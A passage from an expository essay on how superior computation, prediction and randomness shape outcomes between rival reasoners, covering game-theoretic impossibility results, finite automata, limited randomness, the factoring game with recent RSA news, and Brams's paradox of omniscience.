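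Casper gives some reasons to think training could produce such flaws. For example, teaching a system only one school of statistics might make it avoid assigning probabilities to unknown quantities. But the paper surveys puzzles and doesn't test real systems, and it lists several ways the flaws might disappear. A system could read about its flaw and correct it, or build a successor without it. An agent with a poor decision theory can often see that it would do better with another one, if it can switch before the problem arises. Real systems also may not follow any single decision theory consistently enough for these puzzles to apply.

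The best evidence for something like the hypothesis comes from Go. KataGo's tendency to misjudge rings of stones came from training, survived much further training, rarely affects normal games and leads to mistakes that an amateur would avoid. That fits Casper's description closely, except that KataGo misjudges positions rather than following a mistaken principle of choice. KataGo also can't read about its own defeats or decide to retrain itself. The hypothesis is only that such flaws are possible, which seems established for narrow systems. It is still unknown whether they could last in a system that can study and change itself.

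### When two reasoners try to predict each other

A diagonal opponent sees its victim's program. In many conflicts, though, each side sees only the other's past moves and tries to predict the next one. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) proves that in some games, more intelligence on both sides cannot make both predictions better.

Their example is matching pennies for prizes. Ann and Bob, as we may call the two players, play once a day.

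| | Bob shows heads | Bob shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann shows heads** | Bob buys Ann an ice cream | Ann buys Bob a coke |
| **Ann shows tails** | Ann buys Bob a bag of chips | Bob buys Ann a milkshake |

Neither Ann nor Bob knows how much the other likes each prize or minds paying for it. Assume for now that both care only about the current day. Suppose Bob has alternated perfectly for ten days, so Ann expects tails next. Being rational, she shows tails for certain. But if Bob predicts well, he expects this and shows heads, so her prediction was wrong. The same happens with any pair of predictions that leads both players to a definite choice, because one of them would then want to choose differently. So if both predict well, at least one must be about to choose at random.

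A perfectly rational player chooses at random only when both options are worth exactly the same to it. Suppose Bob thinks Ann will show heads with probability 0.127. He is indifferent only if

0.127 × u(buying an ice cream) + 0.873 × u(eating chips) = 0.127 × u(drinking a coke) + 0.873 × u(buying a milkshake)

where u is the value he puts on each outcome. If nature drew these values from a continuous range before play began, the chance that they satisfy this equation exactly is zero. Bob's prediction depends only on his initial beliefs and the moves so far, and only finitely many sequences of moves are possible by any given day. The chance that he will ever be exactly indifferent is therefore also zero. On every day, at least one of them predicts badly.

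The theorem extends this to players who care about the future. It starts from a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives every action positive probability, then adds a small random amount, drawn once, to each payoff. A player learns to predict the other if the average squared error of their next-day forecasts shrinks to zero. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and their play doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium. This holds for any initial beliefs and any learning rule based on observed moves.

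Patient players could follow complicated conditional plans, so a different proof is needed for them. If both predicted well, each would expect a future payoff close to zero, since the payoffs nearly cancel and each could secure about zero by tossing a coin. If one of them were then almost sure to show heads, the other would foresee it and gain nearly a full point that day. So both must randomise for many days in a row. Each must therefore be indifferent between showing heads and tails throughout, which again happens with probability zero.

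Players who can't predict each other can still protect themselves, because each player's security level depends only on its own payoffs. Ann can work out her maximin mixture without knowing anything about Bob's payoffs. Foster and Young note that an outside observer may find regular patterns where the players can't. If each player always plays the best reply to the other's past frequencies, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails approach the equilibrium, though neither player learns to predict the other's next move.

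The proof also assumes that players are perfectly rational, so they randomize only when two options are exactly equally good. It does not apply to a player who would toss a coin when the options were almost equally good, so it does not settle whether slightly imperfect reasoners could learn to predict each other.

### Can a player's beliefs include its equals?

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who start with a probability for each strategy the other might use, update these probabilities as they observe moves, and always play their best reply. They showed that if each player initially gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other actually uses, their predictions become accurate and play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium. They called this condition on the initial probabilities a *grain of truth*.

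The condition is harder to meet than it looks. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, gives the example of two players who each believe the other chooses heads with some fixed but unknown probability. The best reply to such a belief is normally to choose one side with certainty, switching as the evidence changes. So neither player does what the other believes possible, and each is in effect certain that it is the more sophisticated of the two.

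Nachbar proves that this problem is general. In a large class of games, no beliefs can satisfy all of these conditions:

- learnability: a player's forecasts become accurate against any strategy that it considers possible;
- consistency: each player has a nearly best reply among the strategies the other considers possible;
- diversity: if the players consider one strategy possible, they also consider possible certain simple variations on it and replies to it.

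The proof pairs each strategy a player might use with what Nachbar calls its *evil twin*, an opponent's strategy that makes the player's strategy a mistake once the player has learned to predict the twin. In matching pennies, the evil twin of a deterministic strategy is the diagonal opponent. If the player's beliefs are diverse enough to include the twin, and the player can learn to predict it, then the player's strategy fails to be a best reply in at least one situation the player considered possible. The result also covers players who randomise and players who only approximately maximise their payoffs.

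The class includes every game in which, for each player, no single action guarantees the security level. In the table above, these games are matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and Battle of the Sexes. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, objects that in many of these games the evil twin also hurts itself. In Battle of the Sexes, the twin would have to keep going to the event its partner avoids, which leaves both with nothing. A rational opponent who could predict its partner wouldn't do this, so players don't need to be able to learn the twin's strategy.

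Norman shows that many coordination games are no longer a problem if players only need to predict rational play. Repeated matching pennies remains a problem when the players care little about the future, because the twin profits from its behaviour in that game. Norman calls such an opponent an "evil genius".

### Letting the oracle toss a coin

A more radical solution changes what the players can compute. The difficulty already appears in *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised prediction method that considers every computable hypothesis and gives shorter ones more weight. It learns any computable sequence, so no computable opponent can defeat it in the way Legg describes, but this is possible only because no computer can run it. AIXI, an agent built on this method, therefore can't include another AIXI among the environments it considers possible.

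Stronger computing devices do not help by themselves. Suppose every program can use an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that if the oracle's answers are deterministic, the best predictor of programs that use it still can't be computed with that oracle. A stronger oracle would make it possible to compute that predictor, but programs could then use the stronger oracle too, and their best predictor would need an even stronger one.

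A *reflective oracle* ends this regress by sometimes answering at random. A program can query it about whether another program, which may use the same oracle, outputs heads with probability greater than some number p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it is itself more likely than not to output heads, then outputs tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs tails, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs heads, so the answer is wrong in both cases. The only consistent oracle answers yes exactly half the time, so the program outputs heads half the time, which is also the safe strategy in matching pennies.

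*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used such oracles to build agents whose beliefs allow for other agents as powerful as themselves. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) completed the argument for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting. Their class of strategies contains every computable strategy and the best replies of players who are unsure which strategy in the class they face. In a known repeated game, such players eventually play close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future come to choose heads about half the time.

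If the players don't know the game either, they can use *Thompson sampling*. A player using this method picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts on it for a while, then picks again. Over time, the probability that its strategy is approximately a best reply tends to one.

This result is consistent with the impossibility theorems because it avoids some of their assumptions. Wyeth and colleagues explain that one version of Nachbar's theorem assumes that each randomising strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart, which only makes moves that the original makes with appreciable probability. The reflective class contains a randomising strategy with no such counterpart. In round t, this strategy does the opposite of what program number t would do, so it differs from every deterministic program in at least one round.

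Foster and Young's theorem requires payoffs drawn from a continuous range, but the reflective class includes only countably many games. The oracle can also handle programs that never finish in more than one way, and this can make two moves exactly equal in value.

The method can learn partial patterns in an opponent's moves as well as complete strategies. Suppose every second move an opponent makes repeats the one before it, while the other moves follow no computable rule. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this pattern, but Kusum proves that the reflective version learns it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proposes a related framework, "reflective universal inductors", that also lets agents consider the possibility of facing their equals.

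These results describe what consistent beliefs could look like, but they are far from a method that two rivals could use. Some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning a program can approximate their answers ever more closely but cannot compute how close it is. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) praises the approach but considers it a serious limitation that the agents still have unlimited computing power. The players must also share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify, and suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Two hostile superintelligences that developed separately would have no obvious reason to agree on one.

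Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, applies the older theory to language models. Kang treats a model as an agent that draws a guess about its opponent's strategy from its beliefs and acts on that guess, instead of calculating an exact best reply. In repeated games, such agents eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. Simulations of five repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a small open model (Qwen 3.5-27B) agreed with the theory.

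However, Kang assumes that at least one player has a single action that earns that player at least its security level when the rival replies in its own interest. This rules out matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, where a rival who can predict a player's moves profits by countering them.

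## What extra computing power can and cannot win

An opponent who runs another player's program before each move must do more computing than that program does. Many other ways of exploiting a rival also take extra computing power, and how much a player can win with it depends on which resource is unequal. There are precise answers for memory, randomness and computing time, mostly in simple games such as matching pennies.

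### Memory

A simple way to limit a player's memory is to model the player as a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the next state depends on the current state and the opponent's latest move. Tit-for-Tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. An automaton with n states can repeat any fixed sequence of n moves forever.

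Suppose two players use finite automata to play a zero-sum game repeatedly. Each player may choose its automaton at random before the first round, but the automaton itself is deterministic. Elchanan Ben-Porath proved in 1993 that extra states give a player almost no advantage unless there are exponentially many of them. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov 2020) states the result for a player with n states and an opponent with more, where the larger number grows more slowly than any exponential function of n. As n grows, the value of the repeated game approaches the value of a single round. Once n is large enough, a player with n states can therefore secure an average payoff close to the single-round value, even against an opponent with n² or n¹⁰ states.

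Makarov's work on odds and evens (matching pennies) helps explain why. Makarov counts one automaton as beating another if it wins all but finitely many rounds. Suppose the smaller automaton's n states form a ring, and it moves one step around the ring each time it loses. To keep winning, the larger automaton has to repeat the sequence of moves on that ring, so it needs its own ring with the same sequence. Rings for different sequences can't share states. There are about 2ⁿ/n sequences that are not rotations of one another and don't just repeat a shorter pattern, and each needs at least n states. An automaton that beats every n-state opponent therefore needs at least about 2ⁿ states.

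Ben-Porath also showed that an automaton with enough extra states can win by guessing and checking. The larger automaton contains a list of every n-state automaton that its opponent could be. The list has n²ⁿ⁺¹ × 2ⁿ entries, since there are n possible starting states, nⁿ ways to choose the next states after wins, as many for losses, and 2ⁿ ways to assign moves to states. The automaton begins by playing the best reply to the first entry. If it never loses, it doesn't matter whether the guess was right. When it loses a round, it rules out that entry and tries the next. Because both machines are deterministic, the designer can work out beforehand which state the opponent will have reached by then if the next guess is correct.

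Makarov shortened the list. To never lose again, a player needs only the sequence of moves its opponent makes after losing. This sequence eventually repeats, and there are far fewer such sequences than automata. But after a wrong guess, the larger automaton can no longer track its opponent's state. Makarov therefore includes many copies of each sequence, links them in a random order, and proves that at least one order beats every opponent. The number of states needed is 2ⁿ times a polynomial in n.

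For n = 100, the lower bound is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ states. Makarov's construction needs at most about 2 × 10⁴⁰, while the full list of automata would take about 10⁴³⁴.

A computer needs little memory to reach numbers this large, because each extra bit doubles the number of states it can be in. A machine with 134 bits of memory has more than 2 × 10⁴⁰ states, and a laptop has billions of bits. If a 100-state player repeats a cycle of 100 moves, a computer can record the moves and replay them. Ben-Porath's theorem therefore gives real protection only to a player whose cycle is too long for its opponent to record. Against a modern computer, the weaker side needs a large supply of moves that the computer can't predict.

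### Randomness

Playing the safe strategy in n rounds of matching pennies takes n random bits, or one coin toss per round. Budinich and Fortnow (2018) prove in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* that if a player has fewer than n(1 − γ) random bits, where γ is between 0 and 1, an opponent with unlimited computing power can win at least γ per round on average.

Suppose the player has 900 random bits for 1,000 rounds, so γ is 0.1. The opponent knows the player's program but not the values of the bits, so it lists how the player would act for each of the 2⁹⁰⁰ possible bit strings. In every round, it bets on the move that most of the remaining strings would produce, then crosses off the strings that don't match the player's actual move.

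If the candidates split evenly, the opponent gains nothing on average in that round, but it halves its list. If they all agree, it learns nothing but wins a point for certain. If three quarters of them agree, it gains half a point on average and about 0.81 bits of information, measured by the average fall in the base-2 logarithm of the list's length. In general, when a fraction p of the candidates agree, with p at least a half, the expected points and the information together come to at least 1:

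(2p − 1) + [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] ≥ 1

Over 1,000 rounds, points and information must therefore add up to at least 1,000 on average. But the list can supply at most 900 bits of information, because it starts with 2⁹⁰⁰ candidates and always includes the true one. At least 100 must therefore be points, an average of at least 0.1 a round.

A player with 900 random bits can limit its average loss to 100 points over 1,000 rounds against any opponent. It can toss a coin in each of the first 900 rounds and show heads in the last 100. The opponent averages 0 in the first part and wins at most 100 points in the second. On average, the player would lose half a point a round with 500 bits and nothing with 1,000.

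The opponent in this proof has to take a vote among 2⁹⁰⁰ candidates, or about 8 × 10²⁷⁰, too many for any physical computer to go through one by one. Budinich and Fortnow therefore also consider players who run in *polynomial time*, meaning that their computing time is at most some fixed power of the number of rounds, n. Such players can come very close to equilibrium with only n^δ random bits, for any δ above 0 and large enough n, if and only if *one-way functions* exist. With δ = 1/2, for example, a million rounds would take about a thousand random bits. A one-way function is easy to compute, but given its output for a random input, no polynomial-time method has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it.

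If one-way functions exist, cryptographers can use them to build a *pseudorandom generator*, which stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no polynomial-time test can tell from coin tosses. If an opponent could still have a noticeable advantage over a player who used such a sequence, it would have to win some particular round more than half of the time. Against true coin tosses, the opponent wins that round exactly half of the time, so playing a sequence against it and checking who wins that round would test whether the sequence is truly random. This contradicts the assumption that no such test works.

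Conversely, if one-way functions don't exist, neither do pseudorandom generators. If an efficient player then had only a short seed, an efficient rival could predict some of its moves better than chance and would gain by doing so. So no pair of efficient strategies with short seeds could be an equilibrium.

Extra computing time can also let a player defend itself with less randomness. Under an additional assumption about hard problems, Budinich and Fortnow show that a player needs only a multiple of log n random bits if it can compute for long enough and its opponent's running time is limited to a fixed power of n. An opponent with more time could try every possible seed, since so few bits allow only a small number of them. Greater computing power doesn't help a player here to beat an opponent that has enough random bits.

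A weak player with a short secret seed can thus be almost as safe against a far more powerful computer as if it tossed a coin every round. But this depends on the generator's one-way function being hard to reverse. One-way functions can exist only if P ≠ NP, and people trust a particular one mainly because attempts to reverse it have failed. The best-known candidate is the multiplication of two large prime numbers, which is easy to compute, while factoring the product seems hard.

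### Contests of pure computation

In the *factoring game*, Alice names a whole number and Bob tries to find its prime factors. Conventional game theory predicts that Bob always wins, because it ignores the time that calculation takes. In practice, Alice can name a number that Bob's computer could not factor in a lifetime. *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) resolves this discrepancy by reducing a player's payoff with each step of computation. After t steps, the payoff is multiplied by (1 − δ)ᵗ, where δ is the player's discount rate.

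Under this rule, a faster computer is equivalent to a lower discount rate per step. If a prize loses half its value every second, the discount rate is roughly 10⁻⁶ per step for a machine that takes a million steps a second, and roughly 10⁻¹² for one that takes a trillion.

Before discounting, the winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1. Let Alice's discount rate be ε and Bob's ε^c, so c is 2 in the example of the two machines. Alice names a random number with about (1/ε)/log₂(1/ε) binary digits, which is about 50,000 when ε is 10⁻⁶. If each digit takes her one step, she keeps about 95 per cent of her payoff. Bob can compute for roughly 1/ε^c steps before discounting removes most of his payoff, so he needs a method that factors a number of n digits in roughly n^c steps.

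Fortnow and Santhanam study what happens as both discount rates approach zero while Bob's advantage stays fixed at the power c. If some method nearly always factors n-digit numbers in fewer than about n^c steps, Bob wins in every equilibrium. If factoring takes longer than any power of n, there is an equilibrium in which Alice wins, however large c is. In that equilibrium, Bob gives up at once because the attempt would use up his prize. There is also an equilibrium in which Bob wins, but Alice moves first and can choose the one she prefers.

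A better algorithm may help Bob much more than a faster computer. If factoring is as hard as people think, a machine a million times faster lets him factor only somewhat longer numbers, and Alice can respond by adding digits. A new polynomial-time algorithm could change who wins. An intelligent player may discover such an algorithm, which is one reason to distinguish intelligence from computing power.

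The model penalizes players only for steps they take during the game. Fortnow and Santhanam show that if Bob can build a different machine for each discount rate, he can store a table of the numbers Alice might name and their factors, then look up the answer. No physical machine could hold that table for 50,000-digit numbers. Less extreme preparation can still be very effective, as KataGo's attackers showed by doing nearly all their computing before the game.

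Fortnow and Santhanam's other example is the *largest-integer game*, where each player names a number and the larger number wins the prize. This game has no Nash equilibrium, because a player can always gain by naming a larger number than its rival's. When computing time reduces payoffs, there is an equilibrium, but in it both players spend so long producing enormous numbers that the prize is worth almost nothing to either. Giving both players faster computers would make the numbers longer without making the players better off, which fits the claim that strategic problems grow with the players' intelligence.

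### Factoring in late 2026

The encryption and signature system RSA relies on Alice's position in the factoring game. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor the product can read the messages and forge the signatures.

The best factoring method for ordinary computers is the number field sieve. Its running time still grows faster than any power of the number's length, according to *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind. For a number N, the usual estimate of the work is

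exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The largest RSA number that anyone is publicly known to have factored has 896 bits (binary digits). *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that it was factored in September 2026, 16 days after the previous record, RSA-260. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes how Stephen Weis used Anthropic's AI model Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). The computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. By the estimate above, a 1,024-bit number would take about 30 times as much work, and a 2,048-bit number about 35 billion times as much, or a trillion GPU-years.

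In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had found two ways to attack 1,024-bit RSA with less computation. One makes it easier to forge signatures and the other to factor keys (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Antipov's Russian report, *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (2026), says one forgery takes four billion queries and mentions a 3.5-fold reduction in computation. An improvement of that size matters for keys that were already weak, but Alice could offset it by making her number slightly longer.

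A large quantum computer would be a more serious threat. Shor's algorithm factors numbers in polynomial time on such a machine, and researchers keep reducing the estimated resources it would need. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes circuits for factoring 2,048-bit RSA numbers with fewer than a billion Toffoli gates, a basic operation in quantum computing. In the factoring game, Bob could use such a machine to factor numbers quickly, and longer numbers would no longer protect Alice.

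But better theoretical methods don't always help in practice. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports on four papers about lattice problems, which two newer encryption standards rely on. Claude found the results, and Anthropic published them on 30 November. One paper gives a new quantum attack, but carrying it out would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe. According to an Anthropic statement quoted in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the attack is faster than earlier ones only for keys far larger than anyone uses. The other three papers support the security of lattice-based systems. The theorems about the factoring game also describe what happens in the limit, so Alice can't use them to work out exactly how long her number needs to be.

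Some recent findings remain secret. On 2 December, US security agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and their guidance does not describe any algorithm as broken, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The guidance suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet move to newer methods. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) notes that the government hasn't named the algorithms concerned. Four days after the announcement, OpenAI and Anthropic also said that their unpublished research posed no immediate threat to the public (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

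As far as is publicly known, Alice can still beat any Bob who has only ordinary computers. But she can't verify that Bob has no better method, and Bob has good reason to keep one secret. A player who relies on a problem being hard may therefore lose that protection without noticing.

### Finding an equilibrium

When players' interests are mixed, even finding an equilibrium can be computationally hard. *Computer Science and Game Theory* (Halpern, 2008) reports that finding a Nash equilibrium of a game given as a table of payoffs is PPAD-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. Researchers at the time believed that no polynomial-time method could solve PPAD-complete problems. They also believed that these problems were easier than NP-complete ones, partly because every finite game has an equilibrium, so the only difficulty is finding it.

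Finding a good equilibrium seems harder. Deciding whether a game has a Nash equilibrium that gives every player at least a certain payoff is NP-complete. The same question about correlated equilibria, where the players can follow a shared random signal, can be answered in polynomial time. Two rivals who can agree on a trustworthy signal may therefore avoid a computation too hard for either of them.

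Finding a safe strategy can be easier than finding an equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, linear programming finds a safe strategy in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. The same method gives a player its security level in any two-player game, because the player can treat its rival as hostile. The table for a game like Go is far too large to write down, but in small games a weak player can protect its security level with modest computing power.

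A superintelligence might find every equilibrium of a complicated game and still get a bad result because it doesn't know which one its rival will follow. Extra computing power doesn't help if the missing information is what the other player will insist on. In Battle of the Sexes, for example, anyone can find all the equilibria with pencil and paper, but the couple may still end up at different events.

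Extra computing power could help someone manipulate a vote. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when there are at least three options, any voting system that doesn't let one person dictate the result sometimes rewards people for voting against their real preferences. Some systems make these opportunities computationally hard to find. Halpern describes this as a possible protection against manipulation, but it would protect honest voters less well from someone with far more computing power than the designers expected. These hardness results also usually concern the worst case, and typical elections may be much easier to manipulate.

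Extra computing power can even leave both sides worse off. One example is a Prisoner's Dilemma that lasts a known number of rounds, n, and pays each player 3 a round when both cooperate. Halpern reports that if both players are automata with at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ states, the only equilibrium is for both to defect in every round. If at least one player is held to a much lower limit, which still grows exponentially with n, both can average nearly 3 a round in equilibrium once the game is long enough. Itzhak Gilboa and Dov Samet showed in 1989 that limited memory can also give the weaker player an advantage over the stronger one.

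### Secrets that no computation can recover

A message encrypted with RSA contains all the information an eavesdropper needs to read it, and only the difficulty of the calculation protects it. Other secrets don't depend on any calculation being hard. Suppose Alice wants to tell an ally either to attack (1) or to wait (0), and they have secretly shared the result of a coin toss. She sends the digit unchanged if the coin showed heads, and the other digit if it showed tails. A rival who intercepts a 1 knows she meant either "attack" with heads or "wait" with tails. The coin makes both cases equally likely to produce a 1, so the rival's estimate of the chance of an attack should not change.

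A longer message needs one secret toss for every binary digit. Cryptographers call this method the *one-time pad*, and Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that it is perfectly secure. A rival who tried every possible key would produce every possible message of that length and could not tell which one Alice sent. The key must be truly random, as long as the message, and used only once. If Alice uses the same key for two messages, a rival can compare the encrypted texts and see where the original messages differ.

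The same is true of matching pennies, where a player needs one fresh random bit for each round. In both cases, 1,000 coin tosses are enough to protect 1,000 binary choices from an opponent with any amount of computing power, but 900 tosses are not enough.

For a similar reason, extra computing power can't always reveal preferences. In Halpern's example, an auction offers 30 items, and bidders may value a combination at more or less than the sum of its items' values. A full description of one bidder's values can take more than a billion numbers, one for each possible bundle. If the values follow no simple pattern, even an auctioneer with unlimited computing power can't deduce the ones the bidder hasn't revealed.

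A cleverer rival may still get around these protections. It could steal the key, bribe Alice's ally, notice troops preparing to move, or find that the supposedly fair coin favours heads. Greater intelligence probably makes these dangers worse, but they come from how people carry out the method. A one-time pad also would not help a driver in Chicken decide whether to yield.

### Would open access cancel a superhuman program's advantage?

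If the weaker side cannot match a program's computing power, it might at least read the program. Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, argues that this would be enough to prevent any AI from being superhuman in every respect. Ismail makes three assumptions:

- access: a human can read the program's source code, copy its strategy and treat that strategy as fixed;
- rationality: the human plays a best response to it;
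- "freedom of the mind": the program cannot copy the human's brain or predict the human's choices.

Ismail defines a superhuman program as one that earns more than the human in at least one game, is not outperformed by the human in any game, and never plays in a way that experts would judge below average. The two sides swap roles, so an advantage from moving first doesn't count.

The proof uses the *centipede game*, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. The total payoff grows as they continue, but each player would prefer to stop just before the other does. In the only equilibrium where every later choice would also be rational, the first player stops at once, as can be shown by reasoning backwards from the last move. But in experiments, people usually continue for a while and earn much more.

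A program that usually stopped at once would earn less than ordinary people do. In a version with ten moves, a program that stopped immediately more than three quarters of the time could average at most 4.5, below Ismail's benchmark of 5. So a superhuman program must continue at least a quarter of the time. But then a human who has read its code can choose the best moment to stop and earn more than the program in either role. This contradicts the definition of superhuman, so Ismail concludes that no such program can exist. One of the policy recommendations is that research on such systems should be widely accessible.

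The logic resembles the diagonal argument, in which an opponent runs a player's program, and it has the same weakness, because reading a program is much easier than calculating the best response to it. KataGo's code and network were public, yet finding the ring attack took a large search. Assuming that the human is rational in Ismail's sense is like assuming that Bob can factor any number Alice names. The assumption removes the difference in computing power, which is the main reason the program is superhuman.

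Even with unlimited computation, the theorem shows only that a program must fall behind in some game, not that access to the program cancels its advantage in general. Cepheus's strategy for two-player poker is known in full, but an opponent who reads it can win almost nothing on average. The program in the centipede game may also do well despite falling behind. If it continues for a long time and the human stops one move before it would, both can earn far more than they would have by stopping at the start. This is still a failure under Ismail's definition because the human earned more.

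In Chicken, access to the program's code can hurt the human. A human who reads that the program always stands firm will yield. Without access, the human might stand firm, and a programmer who expected that would have less reason to write a program that never yields.

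## When the better predictor gets less

Foreseeing a rival's moves lets a player win every round of matching pennies, but it can be a handicap in Chicken. Suppose the first driver can foresee what the second will do, and the second knows it. The second can then decide to drive straight, and the first has to swerve, because the only alternative is a crash.

### The paradox of omniscience

The political scientist Steven Brams called this the *paradox of omniscience*, and studied it by asking how God, or any superior being, would fare in a game against an ordinary person. In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983), he looks for it among the simplest games, where each player has two actions and ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) without ties. There are 78 such games, ignoring differences in labelling. Chicken looks like this, with the omniscient driver choosing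 the row.

| | Yield | Stand firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Stand firm** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the ordinary driver yields, the omniscient one will stand firm, and the ordinary driver gets a payoff of 2. If the ordinary driver stands firm, the omniscient one will yield, and the ordinary driver gets 4.

In six of the 78 games, including Chicken, the ordinary player gets its best outcome and the omniscient player gets a worse one, and neither has a dominant strategy that would have led there anyway. Each of these games has two equilibria in which neither player randomises, and each equilibrium is the best outcome for a different player. If one player can foresee the other's choice and the other knows it, they end up at the equilibrium that is best for the player without foresight. Three of the six games are versions of Battle of the Sexes. If the wife can foresee her husband's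 choice and he knows it, he goes to the football, which he prefers, and she follows.

In two more games, the ordinary player gains from the other's omniscience but reaches only its second-best outcome. The following game fits Brams's description.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Without foresight, the column player chooses its dominant strategy, Left, and the row player replies with Bottom for its best outcome, a 4. If the row player is omniscient and the column player knows it, the column player chooses Right instead. The row player's best reply is then Top, which gives it only a 2. Both players would prefer Top and Left to this result, but they can't reach that outcome because the row player would answer Left with Bottom.

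Brams's solution is to let the players change their minds. In the *theory of moves*, their first choices are only a starting point. Either player can then switch, the other can respond, and so on, and each looks ahead to where the sequence will end. Suppose both drivers in Chicken are yielding. If the omniscient driver switches to standing firm, the ordinary driver will stand firm too, because the omniscient driver will then back down to escape the crash. The omniscient driver would end up with a 2 instead of a 3, so it keeps yielding, and the ordinary driver keeps yielding for the same reason. Brams calls an outcome a *nonmyopic equilibrium* if neither player, looking ahead this way, would switch.

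Standing firm also no longer works for the ordinary driver under these rules. If the ordinary driver stands firm while the omniscient driver yields, the omniscient driver can switch to standing firm and wait for the ordinary driver to back down. The ordinary driver can foresee this too, so it does better by moving to the compromise first.

Brams also considers *moving power*, the ability to keep switching after the other player has to stop. In Chicken, the superior driver can keep the moves cycling in either direction. In one direction, the ordinary driver's turns come only when both are yielding or both are standing firm, so when it has to stop, it will stop where both yield. In the other direction, it could stop where it alone stands firm. The superior driver chooses the first direction and gets a 3, which is better than the 2 it gets from omniscience alone, but still not a win. Such results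 are common. In *Superior Beings*, Brams counts 57 games in which the players disagree about the best outcome, and in 31 of them a superior being gains nothing from moving power, the power to delay its choice or the power to threaten.

Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, where each player chooses once and the choices stand. This seems right, because the theory of moves avoids the paradox by changing the game. Its reasoning about Chicken requires the players to reach the worst outcome and then leave it, which two countries in a trade war can do but two drivers who have crashed cannot.

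Jordan adds that other divine attributes can also be liabilities in such games, and that omniscience can be an asset. For example, two players who each try to get the best outcome for the other can both end up worse off, but this could not happen to an omniscient player.

### A human who writes 9

In 2011, Vladimir Slepnev described a similar case in which the superior player is a computer program. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) retells it. A human plays the demand game against an agent that can fully simulate the human. The agent uses *updateless decision theory*, meaning it follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything. The human doesn't know the details of the theory but has heard that the agent is a very powerful predictor. The human therefore writes 9, reasoning that the agent will foresee this demand and settle for 1.

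Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of the theory in which the agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each one, it searches for a proof that some policy would lead to that outcome, and it adopts the first policy it finds such a proof for. By simulating the human, the agent can establish that the human writes 9. It can't prove that any policy earns it 2 or more, because any demand above 1 leaves both with nothing. It can prove that writing 1 earns 1, so it writes 1.

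Demanding all 10 would be risky for the human. An agent that predicted this demand would get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to write 0. If the human demands 9, the agent can still gain 1 by writing 1.

The human doesn't need a perfect predictor either. Suppose the agent foresees the demand of 9 and gives way with probability p, and otherwise the demands exceed the total and the human gets nothing. The human then gets 9p on average, which is better than a certain 5 if p is above 5/9. A LessWrong post, *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a smaller version in which the players divide 3 units. There, demanding 2 is better on average than demanding 1 if the prediction is right more than half of the time.

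The agent has made its best response but earns far less than its rival. Soares and Fallenstein find it "unsatisfactory that increased predictive power can harm an agent".

### The tyranny of the weak

In the demand game, the human has to assume that the agent will give way. *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (Gilboa and Samet, 1989) studies a setting where the weaker player has a better reason to assume this. Two players repeat the same game, and each cares about its long-run average payoff. The weaker player has to choose a finite automaton and let it play, while the stronger player can use any strategy.

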